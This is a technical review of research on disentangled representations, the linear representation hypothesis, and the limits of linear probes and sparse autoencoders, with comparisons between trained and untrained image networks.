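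Researchers could instead tune a method on a labelled dataset and reuse the settings on other datasets. Locatello and colleagues tested this by choosing the setting that scored highest for one seed and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and metric but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric was also chosen at random.

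All six metrics except Ridgeway and Mozer's score correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other datasets. The disentanglement score $D$ agreed closely with the mutual information gap, which compares the two units that carry the most information about each factor. That gap is closer to completeness than to disentanglement as defined earlier, so the agreement may reflect these particular models more than a general link between the two properties. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics' estimates differ systematically.

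Stronger penalties made the units' random draws less correlated, as intended. But for nearly all the methods, the means, which researchers use as the representation, became more correlated. Later classifiers also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples when the representation had a higher disentanglement score. Locatello and colleagues warned against reading too much into this result, because few of their models were well disentangled.

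### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

The theorem assumes that a method receives separate images with no other information. Several later approaches also use information about how images relate to one another, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Whitney (2016) used this idea before the theorem, in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*. He trained a network on batches of face images. Within each batch, only one property changed, such as the angle of the head or the direction of the light. He assigned a unit to that property and replaced every other unit's output with its average over the batch, so the assigned unit had to account for all the differences between the images. The method requires someone to record which property changes in each batch.

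Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, showed that such a record is unnecessary. Their data consist of pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, like two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. If a pair differs only in size, a correct code changes in one unit, while a rotated code changes in two. Their theorem guarantees the true factors, up to their order and a one-to-one rescaling of each, under these conditions:

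- The factors are independent and continuous, and the generator that turns them into images is smooth and invertible.
- Every pair differs in the same known number of factors.
- For each factor, two randomly drawn pairs have some chance of having that factor as the only one that both pairs hold constant.

The assumption that some factors stay fixed within a pair rules out the mixed codes, and the third condition ensures that the pairs can single out every factor. In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it. It encodes both images and measures how far apart the two distributions are for each unit. If a unit's distance is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest distances, the algorithm treats the unit as shared and averages its values across the two images.

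The team compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, using five datasets. The models trained on pairs had higher disentanglement scores and remained competitive even when the team used labels to select the best of the others. Most of the models trained on pairs worked best with $\beta = 1$, without the heavier penalty, and the team could choose good ones by reconstruction error, without labels. Better disentanglement was associated with better classifier results on combinations of factors absent from the training data, such as objects of other colors after the classifier had learned shapes only from red ones. However, the team created the pairs by sampling from known factors, which guaranteed that some factors stayed fixed within each pair.

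*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analysed when three kinds of partial information are enough to separate an image's factors: labels for some factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

Video offers a similar assumption without anyone arranging pairs. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames. Most changes were small and a few were large. They modelled the change in each factor with

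$$p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t-1,i}) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\right)$$

and proved that the factors are recoverable up to their order and sign if $\alpha$ is below 2. The proof also assumes that factors change independently, that different factor values never give the same image, and that the model has the right values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$.

The value of $\alpha$ determines whether the penalty can distinguish the true factors from the rotated code. Suppose one factor jumps by 1 and the other stays still, so that each unit of the rotated code changes by 0.71. With $\alpha = 2$, the penalty is the sum of squared changes, which is 1 for both codes. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the sum of absolute changes, which is 1 for the true factors and 1.41 for the rotated code. The value of $\alpha$ that best fit the videos was about 0.5, well below the limit. But Klindt and colleagues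 also found that real factors often change together, a dependence their theorem does not cover. For example, an object moving towards the camera shifts position and grows at the same time.

A third approach uses an auxiliary variable $u$, an extra observation such as a time index or class label. As Locatello and colleagues describe it, the assumption is that the factors are independent once $u$ is known:

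$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u)$$

The variable also has to change the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways. Suppose that size has variance 4 and brightness variance 1 in daytime images, and that these values are reversed at night. The units of the rotated code are uncorrelated in the combined data, but their correlation is 0.6 in the daytime images and −0.6 in the night images. Only the separated code has independent units in both conditions. If the two factors had equal variances by day and by night, the auxiliary variable would not help here.

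More recent work no longer requires each unit to match a factor. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) draw on theory showing that a network trained to classify can recover the factors up to a linear transformation. The theory requires that every factor matters for the classification and that different factor values produce different activation vectors. Since a single unit can still combine several factors, they propose a second step, sparse coding, which searches for a set of directions of which only a few are active for any image. Sparsity thus replaces the paired images or video that earlier methods used to separate the factors.

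The image network ViT-B/16 provides an example of linearity. Its activation vector for a picture of an elephant plus its vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to its vector for a picture with both. Across ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline comparing the two separate pictures ($p < 10^{-5}$), while adding the raw pixels gave no such improvement. Ten examples can support the claim that some objects combine additively in this network, but they do not test whether the network has recovered all the factors in its images.

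### A definition based on symmetry

All of these methods take a list of factors as given. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, started instead from transformations of the world, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour. A set of transformations that can be combined and undone is called a group. Write $w$ for a state of the world, $g$ for a transformation and $f$ for the map from the world to the representation. The first requirement is

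$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

On the right, $g$ acts on the representation. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then making the corresponding change to the representation. The second requirement applies when the group splits into independent subgroups, for example one for movement and one for colour. The representation must then split into matching parts, each of which changes only under its own subgroup.

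A part can contain several units. Ridgeway and Mozer's sine and cosine for an object's orientation form a single part, because only rotation affects them. In three dimensions, turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes do not form independent subgroups, and no representation can give each axis its own part.

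Whether a code is disentangled under this definition still depends on how one divides the transformations into subgroups. A code may mix horizontal and vertical position if all movement in the plane counts as one subgroup, but not if horizontal and vertical movement count as two. The definition also does not remove the impossibility result, because unrelated still images do not show which transformations connect them.

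### Whether people understand disentangled codes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested interpretability directly with people. Each participant saw a target image and a second image that they could change in real time using sliders, with one slider for each unit of the code. They had to make the two images agree closely enough (90% on the measure used for the simpler datasets), but could skip a pair after trying for 30 seconds. The researchers expected people who understood the sliders to know which to move and in which direction.

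The first experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a wave. Both datasets have five known factors. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried five puzzles with each of three models. One used the true factors as its sliders, another was a VAE, and the third was a plain autoencoder, which has no penalty on its code. The table gives the disentanglement score $D$ and the average share of puzzles that people solved.

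| Model | $D$, dSprites | Solved, dSprites | $D$, Sinelines | Solved, Sinelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |

People did better with more disentangled codes, and the differences between the true factors and the plain autoencoder remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. But although the two VAEs had the same $D$, participants found one much harder to use. On a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, they rated the Sinelines VAE about 4, the same as the true factors, and the dSprites VAE above 6. Interviews suggest the difference came from what the sliders controlled. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for the slope and height of the line, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the object diagonally, which one participant found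 confusing. Horizontal and vertical position have much the same effect on the pixels, so the VAE loss does little to discourage mixing them.

Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, in which people looked at example images and guessed whether one hidden unit was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, participants who saw sets of example images scored 81% with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They could match pictures by eye without working out what the unit meant, and some true factors were hard to judge this way, such as a wave's phase, which looks the same at both ends of its range.

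A second experiment used handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors. Another 105 workers each used one of seven models. With five continuous sliders or their equivalent, people solved 38% of puzzles for the plain autoencoder and 40% for the ordinary VAE. They solved 62% for a VAE that penalises dependence between units, and 73%, the highest share, for a model trained with digit labels that had a separate control for the digit. The difference between this last model and the plain autoencoder in puzzles solved ($p = 0.0006$) was not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.00011, but the difference in total error while people worked was.

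Ten students described what they were doing as they used three of the digit models. All ten found the model trained with labels easier to understand than the plain autoencoder, and they often gave its sliders similar names, such as "rotate" and "thickness". For the model that only penalised dependence, the names they gave its sliders included "3-5-6" and "6-7", which suggests that some sliders still blended one digit into another. None of the students claimed to understand any of the digit models completely.

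Ross and colleagues accept that some models may have been easier partly because they can generate fewer images, which leaves fewer wrong settings to try. But people did better with the model that had digit labels than with the one that only penalised dependence, even though the model with labels could reproduce images more accurately. Ross and colleagues expect the task to become unmanageable with many tens or hundreds of sliders, unless only a few matter at a time.

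The shapes, curves and digits in these experiments vary in ways that people already have words for. Whitney argued that disentanglement and interpretability go together only in such familiar domains. His counterexample is a model of stock prices whose best independent factor combines news opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. A separate unit for each would be easier to interpret, even if the combined factor described the market better.

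## Reading object positions from trained and random vision networks

Linearity is a weaker requirement than disentanglement, because a factor needs its own direction but not its own unit. Many networks also seem to form linear representations without being trained to, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Much of the support for the hypothesis comes from linear probes, but probes can also succeed on untrained networks.

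### Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which give each word a vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If a single direction represents gender, the same arithmetic should work for every pair of words that differ only in gender. GloVe embeddings reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy questions, but Lee and colleagues report that they fell below 30% on a larger set. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations in two language models for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

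Similar arithmetic works in image networks. Klindt and colleagues added the vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, and the sum matched the vector for both together. They got a similar match with real photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. Subtracting the vector for a ball from the one for a pink ball and adding the one for an elephant gave roughly the vector for a pink elephant. If such sums worked for every combination of concepts, and small changes in the concepts never caused jumps in the activations, the map from concepts to activations would have to be linear.

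Klindt and colleagues explain this pattern with a theorem that applies to a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss and has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. They acknowledge that real networks probably have fewer dimensions than factors. Simple addition also loses information about which properties belong together, because the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square.

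Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that people make about a concept such as gender:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point in one direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the activations.
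- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activations changes this concept and no others.

They proved how these claims are related in the last layer of a language model. Let $\lambda$ be the model's vector for a context and $\gamma(w)$ its vector for a possible next word $w$. The probability of the word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(w))$, so the log odds of "queen" against "king" are

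$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If every such difference is a positive multiple of one direction $\bar\gamma$, then $\lambda^\top\bar\gamma$ predicts the gender of the next word for every pair. The subspace claim therefore implies the measurement claim. Intervening on gender requires a vector $\bar\lambda$ whose dot product is positive with the gender direction and zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda$ raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but leaves the odds of the French "roi" against "king" unchanged.

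Training does not determine the angles between these directions. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$ changes the angles but none of the probabilities. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different definition of equivalent representations. Park and colleagues chose a measure of angle that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and reported evidence from the language model LLaMA-2 that this measure is consistent with the structure of language. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that such perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere. Lee and colleagues also note that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

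The proofs cover only the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Results also depend on how researchers define the factor. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes were 62% to 75% accurate when discs were labelled black or white, and 99% accurate when they were labelled "my disc" or "your disc". Other factors have no single direction. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a stated model, layer, factor and dataset.

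### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

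$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra 0.1 points on the real task are therefore weak evidence of non-linear grammatical information in ELMo. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

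Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the representation, which avoids tuning the probe for selectivity.

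Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states will help a model answer directly when copied from its written reasoning. The probes could be relying on a state's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.263 for another.

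A control task can show that a probe is memorising, but it cannot show whether the network has learned anything. Object position changes smoothly from one image to the next, while the control task's random labels follow no pattern. A linear probe on an untrained network could therefore predict position but fail on the random labels, which would give it high selectivity.

### Why random features are enough for a linear probe

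Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply this concern to image networks. Their starting point is a known result about random features. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature of the image $x$ with random parameters $\omega$, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. If a factor $z$ varies smoothly enough, it equals a weighted average over all possible features of this kind:

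$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

A layer with $d$ random features contains a random sample from that collection. A linear probe can give the $i$-th feature the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$, which turns the probe's output into the average over the sample. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the true average. For $k$ factors, the total squared error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

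$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

Here $K$ limits the size of the features, and $R$ limits the weights $\beta$ needed to read the factor. Factors that change abruptly require larger weights, and so more features. With $K = R = 1$, 1,200 random features are enough to read twelve factors with a total squared error of at most 0.1, with 90% probability.

A probe can therefore score highly whether the factors account for most of the variation in the activations or only a small part of it. In the second case, the probe finds the factors because the layer contains so many functions of the image. The theorem does not show which case applies to a real network with several hundred units.

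### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and style transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of the factors $z$ if its activation vector $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus a small remainder:

$$y = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon$$

The vector $\mu$ is constant, and the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the factors. This is the encoding equation with an additional condition, that the factors carry most of the variance. An ordinary probe predicts $z$ from $y$, and its score is the forward R². Reverse predictivity uses a linear model in the opposite direction and measures how much of the variance in $y$ the factors explain:

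$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - Wz - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \mathbb{E}[y]\|^2}$$

Suppose a layer has four independent units. Two carry an object's horizontal and vertical position with variance 1 each, and the other two carry properties of the background with variance 4 each. The forward R² for position is 1, but the reverse R² is 2/10 = 0.2.

Two factors can explain at most two dimensions of variation, so even an ideal score may be below 1. The ceiling is the share of variance along the $r$ perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most, known as the leading principal components:

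$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th component and $r$ is the number of factors, excluding constant or redundant ones. In the example, the maximum for any two factors is 8/10 = 0.8, and position reaches a quarter of that.

Spectral concentration measures how well the leading components represent the factors. It is computed by rescaling the top $r$ components to equal variance and averaging the share of each component's variance that is linear in the factors. The example scores 0 because its two leading components represent only the background. If position had variance 4 and the background variance 1, the spectral concentration would be 1 and the reverse R² would reach its ceiling of 0.8.

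The third test trains a linear probe on images in one visual style and applies it to images in another. If a network represents position along the same direction whatever the style, the probe should still work.

A linear world model requires high scores, but high scores are not enough to establish one. A network that represents a factor faithfully but along a curve will score low. Forward R² can also be low for a linearly encoded factor, as in the superposed layer for cities, dates and code.

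### Weight decay as pressure towards linearity

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a simulation with two known factors. They turned each pair of factor values into 256 random cosine features, fed these to small networks and trained the networks to output the original values through a linear readout. They trained some networks with weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. The reverse R² in the table is for networks with 1,024 units.

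| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The untrained network already reached a forward R² of about 1 with roughly 100 units, so the ordinary probe could not distinguish it from the trained ones. Reverse R² separated them at every width. The other tests became less reliable as the networks grew. Spectral concentration for the untrained network rose from 0.16 with four units to 0.71 with 1,024. The networks also became harder to separate with a version of the transfer test that trained the probe on central values of the factors and tested it on outer ones.

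Kutluozen and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the weights the readout needs. If a factor with variance 1 appears along a direction where the activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover it, and the squared weight is 100. At a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 1 is enough. Shrinking the weights therefore favours a network that gives the factors a large share of the variance. But the simulation applied weight decay to all the weights, so it does not isolate the readout's effect, and the decay may also have removed variation that the task did not need.

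With weight decay, two components accounted for 99.57% of the variance, and the square formed by the factor values mapped onto a flat plane in activation space. The network was still strongly non-linear in its inputs. But weight decay does not favour one factor per unit, because rotating the activations and the readout together leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Almost any rotation spreads both factors across the 1,024 units, as in the two-unit rotated code. The simulation therefore shows how to train for linearity without training for disentanglement when the factors are available as labels.

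### DINOv3 and an untrained copy

For a realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene is drawn in an underwater style and a Western style with the same layout, with 10,000 images in each style. They probed the twelve position coordinates of the people and animals. The main network was DINOv3-B/16, which was trained on unlabelled images and represents each image as 768 numbers. The control was the same architecture with random weights.

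| Measure | DINOv3 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation within one style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The "penalty" in the table limits the size of the probe's weights. The untrained network's activations have much less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the same penalty lowers the probe's score more. Tuning the penalty for each network doubled the untrained network's forward R². Most of the remaining difference between the networks came from the animals, which are small in the images.

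Object positions account for much more of the variance in DINOv3 than in the untrained network, but DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model of them. The correlations in the table use the average of the network's vectors for separate patches of the image. With the single summary vector and tuned penalties, the cross-style correlation was 0.46 for DINOv3 and 0.10 for the untrained network. Correlation also ignores errors of scale. When Kutluozen and colleagues used part of the new style to correct the scale, the summary vector's R² across styles was 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other way, so the directions for position transfer only in part.

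Five other image transformers also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. Style transfer was a less reliable sign of learning. For CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, the cross-style correlation was 0.34 after training and 0.31 before.

From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the usual measure, forward R², rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the new measure, reverse R², fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that position was more prominent in the largest model, although it accounted for less of the variance.

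Neither forward nor reverse R² shows that DINOv3 represents position more linearly than raw pixels do. A linear probe on the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels had a forward R² of 0.995. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 17% of the variance in the pixels, or 0.42 of the ceiling. For DINOv3, the corresponding figures were 19% and 0.31, averaged over both styles. Part of DINOv3's advantage over the untrained network may come from preserving information in the pixels that random layers degrade.

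SVG-World also makes the task easier by keeping each person and animal in its own strip of the scene, so a probe can tell them apart by location. On an earlier dataset with two faces that could appear anywhere, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every factor, even with the trained network, and the untrained network did just as well on the faces' position, size and skin colour. Linear readouts from both networks did poorly at matching properties to the right face, a problem Klindt and colleagues described with coloured shapes.

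### Datasets where the untrained network scores higher

The results change on other datasets. Besides dSprites, the team used 3D Shapes (single objects in simple rooms), MPI3D (a robot arm holding an object) and CelebA (face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels). Each table cell gives the score for DINOv3, then for its untrained copy.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
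| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the untrained network has the higher reverse R², although its factors are harder to decode. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the images. When a single object moves against a plain background, its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, and an untrained network that stays close to its input keeps that pattern. On dSprites, the untrained network's activations effectively varied along about two dimensions, and most of their variance was linear in the factors. Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling puts DINOv3 ahead on MPI3D but makes little difference on dSprites.

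The comparison can also depend on how researchers record the factors. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below the untrained network's when angles were recorded as sine and cosine pairs, but 0.08 above it when they were recorded as plain numbers. The difference changed sign in this way for two of the six combinations of network and dataset. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore advise against using reverse R² as a general score of network quality.

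### What else the activations represent

A low reverse R² is arguably not a defect. A network that serves many purposes should represent much besides the positions of a few objects, and each additional property lowers the share of variance that position can explain. Kutluozen and colleagues agree, and do not expect networks like DINOv3 to become linear world models of factors a researcher has chosen, because their training does not reward it. They treat the definition as one end of a scale and suggest reporting reverse R² alongside probe accuracy.

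This weakens reverse R² as a test of interpretability, but a successful probe still does not support the usual inference. In SVG-World, twenty numbers determine every image within a style: the twelve coordinates, plus a facing direction and a skin hue for each of the four people. About 80% of the variance in DINOv3's summary vector is not linear in the coordinates, so it must come from the facing directions and hues, or from non-linear functions of the twenty numbers. Neither the probe's forward R² of 0.88 nor the reverse R² for position alone can distinguish these sources.

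These measurements also do not show whether DINOv3 uses the directions that the probes found. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that steering along a direction from a network with low scores will work on familiar images but become less reliable on new combinations of factors. They leave that experiment to future work.

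## Concepts that are encoded linearly but cannot be read linearly

A linear probe can read object positions from a network that has learned nothing, and it can also miss concepts that a layer encodes linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how probes miss such concepts in superposition. It uses the encoding equation $y = Wz$, where $y$ is the activation vector, $z$ contains the concept values, and $W$ contains the concept directions, called the dictionary. The paper compares methods for recovering $z$ from $y$.

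### Recovering a sparse code

The two-unit layer for city names, dates and computer code shows the difficulty. Suppose a text has a city value of 0.8, a date value of 0.4 and no code. Its activation vector is

$$y = 0.8\,(1,\ 0) + 0.4\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \approx (0.6,\ 0.35)$$

The three feature directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount $t$ leaves $y$ unchanged. Every code of the form $(0.8+t,\ 0.4+t,\ t)$ therefore produces the same $y$, including (1, 0.6, 0.2) and (1.3, 0.9, 0.5). But if features cannot be negative and at most two are active, only $t = 0$ is possible, which gives the original values. Minimizing an L1 penalty under the same non-negativity constraint also gives $t = 0$, because the sum of the values is $1.2 + 3t$ and $t$ cannot be negative.

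Compressed sensing is the theory of when sparsity makes such a problem solvable. A standard condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires $W$ roughly to preserve the length of every sparse vector:

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|h\|^2 \le \|Wh\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\,\|h\|^2 \quad \text{whenever } \|h\|_0 \le s$$

If each input has at most $k$ active concepts, the condition must hold for $s = 2k$, because the difference between two such codes can have up to $2k$ non-zero entries. When $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, $W$ cannot map the difference between two distinct codes to zero, so they never produce the same activation vector.

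In the two-unit layer, $\delta_2$ is ½, which guarantees a unique code when only one feature is active. The condition fails for three non-zero entries because the layer maps (1, 1, 1) to zero. The text with a city and a date has a unique code only because its features cannot be negative. If they could be negative, (0.4, 0, −0.4) would fit the layer's activations equally well.

### How many dimensions linear decoding needs

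A random $W$ very probably satisfies the condition once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of concepts. Recovering the code then takes a non-linear method. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions are necessary if every concept must have a linear probe that reads it to within an error $\epsilon$. They proved that the number grows at least as fast as

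$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

and that a constant times $k^2 \ln m$ is enough.

The $k^2$ factor arises because a linear probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept. To keep the total interference below $\epsilon$ when $k$ concepts are active, each contribution has to stay below about $\epsilon/k$. The overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so making it $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. A non-linear method can avoid this requirement by estimating the active concepts together and subtracting their effects on one another.

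Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring the constants, the two formulas give

$$100 \times \ln(10{,}000) \approx 921, \qquad \frac{100^2}{\ln 100} \times \ln(10{,}000) = 20{,}000$$

A typical language-model layer with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. The constants could change this comparison. In the team's simulations, non-linear recovery became reliable at about twice the value given by the first formula, which would raise 921 to about 1,840.

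The second figure, 20,000, is less secure because Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for errors above $k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt m$, which is 2.24 in this example. Their concept values lie between −1 and 1, so even a probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. The figure therefore illustrates how quickly the requirement grows, but it is not a proven minimum. For a million concepts and an allowed error of 0.1, the proof covers up to 12 active concepts.

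Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each probe doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. This matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a standard SAE encoder computes each unit this way.

Training a network to make every concept linearly decodable would thus discourage superposition. In a layer of fixed width, the network could meet this goal by representing fewer concepts or by activating fewer at a time. This conflict did not arise in the previous section's weight-decay simulation because it had only two factors and as many as 1,024 units.

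### Probes and SAEs on new combinations

A probe can also be perfect on its training data and fail when familiar concepts occur together for the first time. Suppose the probe is trained to classify whether the city value in the two-unit layer is above ½, and the training texts combine cities with dates, or dates with code, but never cities with code. The only straight boundary that classifies all these texts correctly is where "city minus code" equals ½. This causes no errors in training, because code is absent whenever a city is present. But a new text with a city value of 0.9 and a code value of 0.6 gives 0.3, so the probe wrongly classifies the city value as below ½. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy on the new combination is 62.5%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for a layer whose first direction is twice as long, and it gives 75% at these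 angles.

They ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 simulated concepts and random directions, usually with ten concepts active at once. In training, the target concept occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in testing only with concepts from the second half. They compared four approaches:

- **Linear probes** read the concepts directly from the activation vector.
- **SAEs** learn a dictionary and a fixed encoder, which produces a code in a single pass.
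- **FISTA on a learned dictionary** works out each code separately. It starts from zero and repeats two steps: it adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. During training, it alternates with updates to the dictionary.
- **FISTA on the true dictionary** shows what is achievable when the directions are known, which is possible only in a simulation.

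They measured recovery by matching each unit of a code to one concept and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. They also trained the same type of classifier on each method's codes to predict whether the target concept was above ½.

With the true dictionary, FISTA had a recovery score of at least 0.83 at every size and classified about 97% of new combinations correctly, so the information was present in the activations. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, FISTA on a learned dictionary had a recovery score of about 0.98. Its accuracy on new combinations was 88%, compared with 68% for the linear probe. All the SAEs did worse than the probe, and more data hardly helped. Two types levelled off at recovery scores of 0.35 to 0.45, while a third fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

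A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem either. In a small example with three concepts, an SAE with an extra layer of 256 units in its encoder recovered the combinations from training almost perfectly, but it misidentified every example of the new combination as one of them.

At 10,000 concepts, the linear probes' recovery score was only 0.07, but the probe for the target concept still ranked new examples well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93. High probe accuracy on one label is therefore weak evidence that a layer's other concepts can be decoded linearly. A training target based on such a probe could also reward a shortcut like "city minus code", unless the developers tested the probe on withheld combinations.

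### The learned dictionary as the limiting factor

An SAE can fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong ones. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whereas FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95 when there were few enough concepts. They concluded that the SAE's learned dictionary was the limiting factor.

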